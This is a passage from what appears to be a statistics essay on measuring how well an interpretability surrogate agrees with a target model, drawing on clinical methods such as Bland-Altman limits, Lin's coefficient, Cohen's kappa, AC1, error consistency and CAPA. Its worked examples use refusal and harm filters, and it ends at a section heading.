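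#### Why the average goes on the horizontal axis

Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, explain why plotting the differences against the established method can mislead, though many researchers prefer this to plotting them against the average. If random error raises the established reading, it also lowers the difference (new minus established). The graph will then tend to slope downwards even if the new method is equally good at every level.

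They demonstrated the problem with 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, taken from the finger (the new method) and the arm (the established one). The difference between the readings had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and 0.44 with the finger reading, so plots of the difference against each reading sloped in opposite directions. Its correlation with the average of the two was 0.17, which suggested that the bias did grow slightly with blood pressure. *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2* (Krouwer, 2008) argues for plotting the difference against X, rather than the average, when X is a reference method. An interpretability surrogate is closer to that case.

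#### How well each instrument agrees with itself

An instrument that gives different readings for the same person can't agree closely with any other instrument. Bland and Altman therefore recommend using each method at least twice on each person to measure its repeatability. About 95% of repeat readings are expected to be within 43 litres per minute of each other for the large meter, and within 56 for the small meter.

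Random variation within each meter would by itself produce limits of about ±50, but the actual limits were nearly ±80. So more than half of the variance in the differences between the meters seems to come from the meters reading particular people differently, though 17 people are too few to be confident of this.

### Fixing a tolerance in advance

The limits of agreement estimate how far apart two methods' measurements are likely to be, and doctors have to decide whether a difference that large matters. Bland and Altman thought a difference of 10 litres per minute would not affect a patient's treatment, while a difference of 100 probably would. They advise choosing the largest acceptable difference before the study, to help interpret the results and decide how many people to measure.

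Statistical significance can't replace this judgement. The breathing meters failed even though they had no significant bias. In a comparison of two ways to measure oxygen in the blood, the mean difference of 0.42 percentage points was statistically significant, but Bland and Altman accepted the new method because the limits of agreement, −2.0 to 2.8 points, were narrow enough for clinical purposes.

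A standardised coefficient can't by itself show that one instrument can replace another. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, distinguish agreement, expressed in the units of measurement, from reliability, usually expressed as a number between 0 and 1. They note that such estimates have no direct connection to clinical usefulness, and that a value good enough in one setting may not be in another.

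Some fields derive a tolerance from the established method's error. *Cardiac Output Monitoring* (Odor, Bampoe and Cecconi, 2017) describes a common rule for devices that measure how much blood the heart pumps per minute. The usual reference method has an error of about ±20%. If a new device is equally precise, their errors combine to √(20² + 20²), or about 28%, which researchers round up to 30%. A device passes if its limits of agreement are within 30% of the average reading.

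This rule fails if the reference is more precise than expected. If the reference has an error of ±10%, a device with an error of ±28% would still pass, because their combined error is just under 30%. Odor and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the reference's precision in each study.

#### Prostate volume

Babaei Jandaghi, Shakiba and colleagues (2015) followed this advice about tolerances in *Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography*. Doctors usually estimate prostate volume with an ultrasound probe in the rectum, but scanning through the abdomen would be more comfortable. Three earlier studies had reported correlations of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.84 between the two methods. Before scanning 40 patients both ways, Babaei Jandaghi and colleagues decided that a difference of more than 5 mL would matter.

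The correlation was 0.99 and the mean volumes differed by only 1.5 mL. But the limits of agreement were −6.9 to 9.8 mL, so the abdominal scan failed. If the differences followed a bell curve, about a quarter of patients had a difference larger than 5 mL. The sample was small, but a 95% confidence interval for the upper limit, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 7.5 to 12 mL, all of which is outside the tolerance.

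The same radiologist did both scans in one session, and knowing the first result may have influenced the second. That would probably have made the methods look more similar than they are. The study's conclusion about the prostate's individual dimensions is less convincing, because it compared differences in millimetres with a tolerance in millilitres.

#### What researchers use in practice

Limits of agreement are now the standard method, but researchers still use the older ones. In *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (2012), Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues reviewed 210 comparisons published from 2007 to 2009. Of these, 85% used limits of agreement, 28% used correlation coefficients, and 18% used comparisons of means. One in ten relied entirely on methods that the reviewers considered inappropriate.

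One of these studies compared three ways of measuring how much fat people eat. The correlations between them ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, and the study reported good concordance because all were statistically significant. Another study, with 17 participants, concluded that a method of tracking bones was excellent because its average difference from the older method was not significantly different from zero. That test checks only aggregate matching, and in a small study it can miss even a large bias.

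The 85% figure may be too high for medicine as a whole, because Zaki and colleagues searched for papers containing the word "agreement". Their warning that one in ten validated instruments may be inaccurate goes further than their evidence. They counted papers that used the wrong statistics, but an instrument validated that way can still be accurate.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Some researchers want a single number that, unlike correlation, falls when one method reads higher than the other. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed one in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). For two sets of readings, x and y, it is:

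2 × covariance of x and y ÷ (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

The concordance correlation coefficient equals 1 only if every pair of readings is identical. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* shows that it is the ordinary correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in average and spread, so the callipers and half-callipers would score below 1.

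Lin's coefficient still depends on the range of cases. The paper *imply*, on estimating the mix of cells in a tissue, writes the coefficient as 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average squared difference between paired readings, and the denominator is what that average would be if the two sets of readings were independent. More varied cases increase the denominator without necessarily changing the numerator, so the coefficient can rise even when the paired readings are no closer.

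Lin's coefficient rises with the spread of the readings, even when the differences between two methods stay the same size. If two unbiased methods vary equally and their differences have a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is 0.50 when each method's readings have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.94 when they have a standard deviation of 3. The breathing meters also have a coefficient of about 0.94, calculated from the published readings, although Bland and Altman found their limits of agreement unacceptable.

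Lin and colleagues later proposed two measures that don't have this built-in dependence, and *Health status in routine clinical practice* describes them briefly. Coverage probability is the share of cases in which two measurements differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The total deviation index starts from a chosen share of cases and gives the difference they stay within. Both are easy to apply to a surrogate with numerical outputs, and coverage probability most directly addresses whether the surrogate can replace the original model.

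### A surrogate with perfect correlation and wrong labels

The same calculations apply to any surrogate that produces a number for each input. Suppose a target refuses a request when its log-odds of harm are above 0, which means a probability above 50%. A surrogate uses the same threshold, but its log-odds are always 0.8 times the target's, plus 0.5.

The correlation is exactly 1. But the surrogate's log-odds are above 0 whenever the target's are above −0.625, so the surrogate refuses every request for which the target's log-odds are between −0.625 and 0, while the target answers all of them. These are requests to which the target assigns a 35% to 50% probability of being harmful.

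How often this happens depends on the requests. The table assumes that the target's log-odds follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for a varied set of requests and 1 for a set with more borderline cases.

| Measure | Varied requests | More borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Mean difference, surrogate minus target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
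| Limits of agreement | −0.28 to 1.28 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| Requests with opposite labels | 12% | 23% |

The limits of agreement are narrower for the borderline requests, but the surrogate gives the wrong label almost twice as often because more of them are close to the threshold. Researchers who care about decisions therefore need to count changed labels as well as measure numerical differences.

A plot of the differences would show the problem, because the points would lie on a straight, downward-sloping line. It would also suggest a correction, which is to subtract 0.5 from the surrogate's log-odds and divide the result by 0.8. This reproduces the target's log-odds exactly.

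Bland and Altman allow a similar correction when two methods use different units. Researchers can use regression to predict the old method's reading from the new method's, then check whether the range of likely errors around each prediction is narrow enough. The squared correlation that Chlenski and colleagues used likewise measures how well a surrogate could match its target after rescaling.

### Tests that answer yes or no

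Many medical tests only report whether a patient has a condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these tests, explains how to compare them in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). If researchers have a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the condition, they should report sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative).

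Often the only comparator is another imperfect test. Researchers can do the same arithmetic, but under the guidance they should call the results positive and negative percent agreement, because the comparator may be wrong. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparator's positives that the new test also finds positive, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives.

The guidance uses two invented sets of results for 572 patients to show why both figures are necessary.

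| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 40 |
| Only the new test positive | 1 | 19 |
| Only the comparator positive | 19 | 1 |
| Both tests negative | 512 | 512 |
| Overall agreement | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Positive percent agreement | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Negative percent agreement | 99.8% | 96.4% |

If the comparator were a target model that refuses harmful requests, surrogate A would miss about a third of its refusals, while surrogate B would miss almost none but refuse 19 requests that the target answers. Overall agreement hides this difference because the target and the surrogate both answer most requests. The FDA therefore discourages relying on overall agreement or Cohen's kappa alone.

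The numbers for test B are those for test A with the two tests' roles reversed. Positive percent agreement therefore depends on which test is the comparator, and under the guidance, researchers should state which calculation they did. For surrogates, the right calculation depends on where the analyst starts. An analyst looking for the target's refusals needs the share of them that the surrogate also makes, which is 68% for surrogate A. If the analyst instead picks one of the surrogate's refusals to explain, the relevant figure is the share of the surrogate's refusals that the target also makes, which is 98%.

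#### Changing the patients changes the agreement

Percent agreement also depends on how common the condition is. In another of the guidance's invented examples, 51 of 220 patients have a condition, overall agreement is 95.9%, and positive percent agreement is 90.9%. Quadrupling the number of healthy patients, without changing how either test behaves within the sick and healthy groups, raises overall agreement to 97.5% but lowers positive percent agreement to 76.8%.

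The new test repeats a smaller share of the comparator's positives when the disease is rarer, because the comparator wrongly flags some healthy patients and the new test usually doesn't flag the same ones. When more of the patients are healthy, these mistakes make up a larger share of the comparator's positives. For the same reason, a surrogate that repeats most of a filter's refusals on a test set full of harmful requests may repeat a much smaller share in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare.

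#### Don't correct the disagreements afterwards

The FDA also warns against a practice called discrepant resolution. Researchers use a third test on the patients for whom the first two disagree, then change the comparator's result wherever the third test agrees with the new one. In the 220-patient example, this raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The practice can only raise apparent agreement, even if a coin flip replaces the third test, because nobody retests the patients for whom the first two tests agree.

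The two tests can also be wrong when they agree. In the example, both are wrong for seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree.

Someone testing a surrogate could easily make the same mistake by reviewing the cases where the surrogate and target disagree and excusing those the surrogate got right.

### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Medicine also uses "surrogate" in another sense. A surrogate endpoint is a result that a trial can measure early, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. It predicts a different, later event, so limits of agreement don't apply.

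Statisticians distinguish two kinds of validity for surrogate endpoints. An endpoint has individual-level validity if patients with better values tend to have better outcomes. It has trial-level validity if a treatment's effect on the endpoint predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome. Researchers usually check trial-level validity by comparing many trials.

Individual-level validity doesn't guarantee trial-level validity. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those heartbeats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients taking them died at a higher rate than patients taking a placebo.

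Researchers could test an interpretability surrogate for a rough equivalent of trial-level validity by making the same change to the surrogate and the target model and checking whether the effects match. For example, they could add an instruction to both models' prompts and compare the changes in their refusal rates. If the effects match across many such changes, the surrogate is useful for predicting how another change will affect the target's refusal rate, even if the two models refuse different requests.

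This is stronger evidence than a correlation between accuracies on different tasks, because comparing each model with itself before and after the change removes much of the effect of task difficulty. The range effect can still occur, though, since a few changes with very large effects on both models could produce a high correlation even if the surrogate is useless for predicting small effects.

### Where the clinical analogy holds and where it breaks

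The clinical methods transfer well to surrogates with numerical outputs. Researchers can pair the outputs by input, examine the differences in the original units, and check whether those differences depend on the size of the output. They can also decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. Free text is harder because answers can't be subtracted, so researchers first need a score or a rule for deciding when two answers are equivalent.

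When researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity, the target defines the right output, so every disagreement is the surrogate's error, even if the target's answer is factually wrong. This is the most important difference from comparing two medical tests, where either test may be wrong when they disagree. The FDA points out that a new test can agree poorly with its comparator because it is better, and that no statistical method can distinguish this from the new test being worse.

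Bland and Altman objected to plotting the differences between two methods against the established method's readings because those readings contain random error. A target that always gives the same output for the same input has no such error, so Krouwer's argument for plotting against the reference method is more persuasive here. If a surrogate is fitted by least squares with an R² of 0.92, its outputs are, on average, only 92% as far from the mean as the target's. Plotted against the target's output, the differences (surrogate minus target) would slope downwards because the surrogate really does understate the target's highest risk estimates.

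Researchers can also query a target model far more freely than they can measure a patient. Babaei Jandaghi and colleagues studied 40 patients, each of whom had to undergo an uncomfortable scan. Researchers can run a model on many thousands of inputs, and they can change one word of an input and run the model again without the first run affecting the second. Small samples are therefore harder to excuse, although access to commercial models costs money and may be restricted. But the FDA notes that adding subjects to a clinical study does nothing to reduce bias. Similarly, a few hundred well-chosen inputs may be more useful than a million unrepresentative ones.

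If the target is deterministic, it always gives the same output for the same input, so any disagreement is due to the surrogate's error. The 30% rule for heart monitors allows for error in the reference, so it would be far too lenient here.

Repeatability still matters for many chatbots, however, because their output is partly random. Suppose a target refuses a certain request in 80% of runs. Two runs of the target would give the same decision only 68% of the time, and a perfect copy would agree with the target no more often than that. A surrogate that always refuses the request would agree more often, 80% of the time, even though the target sometimes answers. For such targets, researchers should run both models several times on each input and compare their refusal rates.

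Measurement errors in medicine often follow a bell curve, but a surrogate's errors can be concentrated in a few kinds of input. The surrogate from the previous section was perfect except for 6% of patients, for whom it was off by half a standard deviation. If it was always too low for them, the limits of agreement would be about −0.26 to 0.20 standard deviations, and every affected patient would fall outside them. The limits would still look reassuring because they are only meant to contain about 95% of cases. Plotting all the differences would show the affected patients as a separate cluster.

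Two medical instruments can be interchangeable even if they work in different ways. A doctor who replaces a mercury thermometer with an electronic one only needs the new one to give the same temperature. People who study an interpretability surrogate often also need it to produce its outputs in the same way as the target, and none of these clinical methods can test that.

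## Which statistic shows agreement beyond chance?

Two models that rarely flag anything will agree on nearly every input, even if they flag different ones. Suppose a target model and its surrogate each flag 20 of 1,000 requests as harmful, with 10 requests flagged by both.

| | Surrogate flags | Surrogate doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Target doesn't flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
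| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The models give the same output on 10 + 970 requests, so their raw agreement (the per-example agreement of earlier sections) is 98%. But the surrogate repeats only half of the target's flags. A surrogate that never flagged anything would also have 98% raw agreement, because it would match the target on the 980 requests that the target did not flag.

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that discount the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Most have the same form:

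(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement, so two well-known ones give 0.49 and 0.98 for the table above.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. It defines chance agreement as how often two independent raters would agree if they used each label as often as the real raters do. In the example, each model flags 2% of requests. Two independent models with that flag rate would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of requests and both leave 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% unflagged, so chance agreement is 96.08%.

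kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 ÷ 0.0392 ≈ 0.49

Chance alone would produce about 39 disagreements in 1,000 requests. The surrogate has 20, so it avoids about half of them. For the surrogate that never flags a request, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 98%. This equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Bland gives a similar example with 100 subjects in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. Observer A says "yes" to 20 of them. Observer B also says "yes" to 20, including 10 of A's, while observer C always says "no". B and C both agree with A on 80% of subjects, but B's kappa is 0.37 and C's is 0. A fourth observer, whose answers are unrelated to A's, still agrees with A on 68%.

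This also happens with real models. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models label the answers that medical chatbots gave to patients. One label recorded whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, which few answers did.

| Pair of evaluators | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
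| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

The figures fit a Llama evaluator that never used the label. In that case, OLMo used it for 2.42% of answers and Qwen for 3.78%. Since OLMo and Qwen disagreed on 3.76% of answers, they must have both used the label on 1.22%. These shares give a kappa of 0.375, the reported value. So the pair with the highest raw agreement probably included an evaluator that gave every answer the same label.

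When a model chooses between ordered labels, such as "refuse", "answer partly" and "answer", weighted kappa counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. If the weights are the squared distances between numbered labels, weighted kappa equals Lin's concordance coefficient from the previous section.

### The dispute over kappa

In *High agreement but low Kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) discussed two results that many researchers find paradoxical. One is that the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when one label dominates. If the target and surrogate each flagged 500 of the 1,000 requests, with 490 flagged by both, they would still agree on 98%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.96 instead of 0.49.

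The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels with different frequencies. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, compares two pairs of raters who each agree on 60 of 100 subjects. In the first pair, the raters call 60 and 70 subjects positive, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they call 60 and 30 positive, and kappa is 0.26. Chance agreement is 54% for the first pair and 46% for the second, so the same 60% agreement exceeds chance by more in the second pair.

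Bland gives a formula for the effect of prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive. Suppose two raters each classify a case correctly with probability q, whatever its true class, and their errors are independent. If the prevalence is p, then

kappa = p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of cases regardless of how many are positive. But their kappa falls from 0.64 when 50% of cases are positive to 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%.

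Gwet considers this a serious fault, arguing that if raters are good at recognising both classes, a sensible coefficient should be high whether the condition is common or rare.

The raters' positive labels coincide less often when the condition is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, each rater flags 10.8% of cases, mostly by mistake, and both flag 1.8%. If one rater flags a case, the chance that the other does too is about 17%, compared with 82% when half the cases are positive. Kappa's sensitivity to prevalence is therefore useful for judging whether a surrogate's flags can stand in for the target's, although it is inconvenient for measuring the raters' skill.

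When flags are rare, kappa is close to twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both models. In the example, this ratio is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.50, and kappa is 0.49. The 970 requests that neither model flagged barely affect kappa, because chance would produce nearly all of that agreement.

Kappa depends on prevalence, so kappas from different test sets aren't comparable. A teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, suggests balancing the two classes when planning a study. Bland warns that a sample that overrepresents rare cases will give a higher kappa than the population. Like positive percent agreement, kappa can therefore be much higher on a test set full of harmful requests than in ordinary use.

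Verbal labels for kappa don't solve this. A kappa of 0.49 counts as "moderate" agreement on both scales that Bland lists, but the surrogate misses half of the target's flags. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the surrogate is for.

### Coefficients meant to replace kappa

One remedy, prevalence-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels. The formula becomes 2 × observed agreement − 1, which gives 0.96 in the example. This is the same as a 1954 coefficient that Gwet calls S. Because it only rescales raw agreement, surrogates with the same raw agreement get the same score, so the surrogate that never flags also gets 0.96.

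Gwet objects that S gives 0 to raters who agree on half of the cases, when that should count as some agreement. The objection isn't very convincing, since two people flipping coins would also agree half the time.

Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, calculates chance agreement as 2P(1 − P), where P is the average share of cases that the two raters flag. The usual reasoning is that raters guess only when a case is hard. If nearly all cases get the same label, most of them were probably easy, so few of the agreements can be due to luck. In the example P is 0.02:

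chance agreement = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0392) ÷ (1 − 0.0392) ≈ 0.98

The 3.92% also appeared in the calculation of kappa, as the rate at which two independent models would *disagree*. AC1's chance agreement equals kappa's chance disagreement, at least when both models flag equally often. So as flags become rarer while raw agreement stays fixed, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

The next table compares four surrogates for a target that flags 20 of 1,000 requests. It also includes quantity and allocation disagreement, which the next subsection explains. The last column gives the average result for a surrogate that picks 20 requests at random.

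| | Flags 20, shares 10 | Never flags | Flags 40, shares all 20 | Flags 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96.1% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.959 |
| Quantity disagreement | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Allocation disagreement | 2% | 0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Target's flags that the surrogate repeats | 50% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
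| Surrogate's flags that the target shares | 50% | no flags | 50% | 2% |

For a rare label, AC1 is little different from raw agreement. It is very slightly higher for the surrogate that never flags than for the one that finds half of the target's flags. A surrogate that picks requests at random gets 0.96, and so would one that flagged 20 requests and missed all of the target's.

Several papers nevertheless recommend AC1. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that AC1 stayed close to raw agreement when kappa was low or negative. But in the example with a negative kappa, the raters never both gave the same item one of the two labels, so a low value seems right if that label matters. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests replacing kappa with a coefficient such as AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. Nearly every filter for harmful requests would meet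 that condition, and AC1 would then fail to expose a surrogate that does nothing.

Geijer and colleagues point out that AC1 and kappa aren't comparable, so the usual verbal labels for kappa don't apply to AC1.

### Disagreement in quantity and in allocation

In *Death to Kappa* (2011), a paper on the accuracy of maps made by remote sensing, Robert Pontius and Marco Millones proposed abandoning kappa and splitting the overall rate of disagreement into two parts. Quantity disagreement comes from the two models using the labels with different frequencies. With two labels, it is the difference between the shares of inputs that the models flag. Allocation disagreement is the rest, which comes from the models giving the labels to different inputs.

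The original surrogate flags as many requests as the target, so its 2% disagreement is all allocation disagreement, while the surrogate that never flags has only quantity disagreement. Knowing which kind a surrogate has helps in repairing it. If a surrogate produces a score and flags too few requests, lowering its threshold may fix the quantity, but no threshold will help much if it gives high scores to the wrong requests.

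Kappa can hide this difference. Suppose two raters label 16 cases, and one calls 15 positive while the other calls just one of those 15 positive. They disagree on 14 cases, and kappa is 0.01. If each rater instead calls a different single case positive, they disagree on two cases, and kappa is −0.07. Kappa is lower for the second pair, even though they disagree one-seventh as often.

But the split can also give identical results for surrogates that behave differently. The surrogate that never flags misses all of the target's flags and the one that flags 40 requests misses none, yet both have 2% quantity and 0% allocation disagreement. Giving the quantity difference a plus or minus sign would separate them. A sign wouldn't separate the original surrogate from the one in the pair that each flag 500 requests and share 490, because both have 0% quantity and 2% allocation disagreement. The original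 surrogate repeats 50% of its target's flags, while the one in the pair repeats 98%.

### Why researchers should publish the full table

Readers can calculate all of these statistics from the four counts, but they can't recover the counts from one coefficient. A surrogate with a kappa of 0.49, for example, could disagree with its target on 2% of inputs, as here, or on about 25% if each flagged half of the inputs.

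*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that kappa is a relative measure, while doctors need an absolute one to answer questions such as how likely a second doctor is to confirm a diagnosis. The paper recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results. In one of its examples, two rheumatologists examine 46 sets of X-rays. Both see the disease progressing in 33 sets, neither does in five, and they disagree on the other eight. Agreement on progression is 2 × 33 ÷ (2 × 33 + 8), or 89%, and agreement on no progression is 2 × 5 ÷ (2 × 5 + 8), or 56%.

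These formulas treat the two raters alike, but a surrogate has a target to reproduce, so the two directional percentages from diagnostic testing are more informative. For the surrogate that flags 40 requests, they show that it flags every request the target flags, but that half of its flags are on requests the target does not flag. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends kappa to several raters and overlapping categories. It also advises checking each category's contribution, because an overall coefficient can hide a problem in one category.

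In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added misleading hints to medical questions and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether a model's reasoning or response mentioned the hint. A person then labelled 100 of these texts without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on 97. Kappa and AC1 were the same, 0.94, because neither label was rare.

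None of those numbers shows that all three disagreements were of the same kind. Each time, the hint was a fabricated clinical claim, and the judge saw a mention of it where the person saw none. Of the 14 texts with such hints that the person labelled silent, the judge labelled only 11 silent. The study may therefore underestimate how often models fail to mention fabricated claims, though 14 texts are too few to tell by how much.

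### Error consistency

None of the statistics so far uses the correct answers. Two accurate filters will flag many of the same requests because those requests are harmful, so a high kappa may reflect only the filters' accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore proposed error consistency, which is kappa computed on whether each model is right or wrong on each request.

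Observed agreement is now the share of inputs on which the model and its surrogate are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is the earlier figure for independent errors, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two accuracies.

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the flagging example, error consistency depends on which requests are harmful. Suppose the only harmful requests are the 10 that both models flagged. Each model then has 10 false alarms and an accuracy of 99%. Chance agreement is 98.02%, and error consistency is (0.98 − 0.9802) ÷ 0.0198, or about −0.01. Suppose instead that none of the 1,000 requests is harmful. Each model then has 20 false alarms, 10 of them shared, and error consistency is 0.49.

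Kappa is 0.49 in both cases, but the models share no errors in the first case and half of their errors in the second. Someone could learn much about the target's mistakes from the surrogate's only in the second case.

The decision trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks show the same effect in real data. The accuracies and agreement rates given earlier are enough to calculate error consistency.

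| Task | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (derived) | Error consistency (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 71.9% | 0.79 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 80.5% | 0.27 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 86.5% | 0.44 |
| Party affiliation from votes | 95.9% | 84.4% | 0.74 |

The heart-disease and protein-coding trees agree with their networks almost equally often, but error consistency is 0.79 for the heart-disease tree and 0.44 for the protein-coding tree. The protein-coding network and tree are both more than 91% accurate, so they would agree on 86.5% of examples even if their errors were independent. Much less of their agreement can therefore be attributed to the tree's resemblance to the network.

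#### Limits of the measure

Error consistency can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. If a target is 90% accurate and a surrogate repeats all of its errors but adds enough of its own to fall to 80%, they agree on 90% of inputs and chance agreement is 74%. Error consistency is then 0.62, the highest value possible at these accuracies. Researchers should compare their result with this maximum, which they can calculate from the two accuracies.

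Some other coefficients use one average accuracy for both models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the accuracies separate, because the same rate of agreement is more surprising, and should count for more, between models with 20% and 80% accuracy than between two models with 50% accuracy. Gwet objected to this property in kappa. The paper's example uses two-option questions and 50% agreement, which is impossible for the first pair because those models can agree on at most 40% of the questions. The argument works just as well at a lower rate of agreement.

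Error consistency is also imprecise when models make few errors. If two models are each 99% accurate on 1,000 inputs, each makes 10 errors, and every additional shared error raises error consistency by about 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues recommend test inputs on which accuracy is better than guessing but not perfect. They also simulate independent models to find how far error consistency could differ from zero by chance alone.

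### Networks that resemble each other more than people

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to ask whether image classifiers make the same mistakes as people. In earlier experiments, ten people had sorted images, shown for a fifth of a second each, into 16 categories such as car or dog. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same images to 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some images were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

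They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. It had the best results on a benchmark that measures, among other things, how well a network predicts the activity of neurons. CORnet-S is therefore a surrogate in the sense used here, with the brain as its target. The table gives results for the images with conflicting shapes and textures.

| Pair | Error consistency |
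|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 0.331 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and people | 0.068 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and people | 0.080 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's mistakes closely resembled an ordinary network's and barely resembled a person's. Although it led on the benchmark, it did no better on this measure than even a network from 2012.

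The gap between networks and people was similar for line drawings. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made errors that were more human-like on silhouettes but slightly less human-like on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both about 96% accurate.

Error consistency between two people was only about 0.33, so it would be unreasonable to expect a network to reach 1 with a person.

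Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks probably use very different strategies. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same sorted list by different steps, so comparing their outputs could never tell them apart.

Two networks can have high error consistency without one copying the other. The highest value for any two networks was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Neither was trained to imitate the other, but both had learned from the same photographs, which may be why they tended to misclassify the same images. So a surrogate with an error consistency of 0.7 might be no closer to its target than an unrelated network would be. To find out, researchers need something like the independent-teacher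 control that Stanton and colleagues used.

### CAPA, which counts different mistakes as disagreement

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers, which is possible when questions have more than two options. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. They get the same 40% of questions right and choose different wrong options on the rest. Their error consistency is 1, although they give the same answer to only 40% of questions.

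Error consistency also ignores how confident the models are. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical. Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, to address both problems.

For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. This is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA averages this over all questions to get the observed agreement.

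For chance agreement, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. If every question has k options, then

chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) ÷ (k − 1)

Dividing by k − 1 reflects an assumption that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If the number of options, k, varies, CAPA uses the average of 1 ÷ (k − 1). The last step uses the same formula as kappa.

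If the two models in the four-option example always put all their probability on one option, observed agreement is 0.40 and chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.36 ÷ 3, or 0.28. CAPA is then 0.12 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.17, while error consistency is 1.

Goel and colleagues also give an example with probabilities, using two questions with two options each.

| | Model 1: option A, option B | Model 2: option A, option B | Correct option |
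|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | A |
| Question 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | B |

Both models prefer A on both questions, so each is right once and wrong once, and error consistency is 1. For CAPA, the products add up to 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, which gives an observed agreement of 0.61. Each model assigns the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.505 and CAPA is about 0.21.

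#### A perfect copy can get a low CAPA

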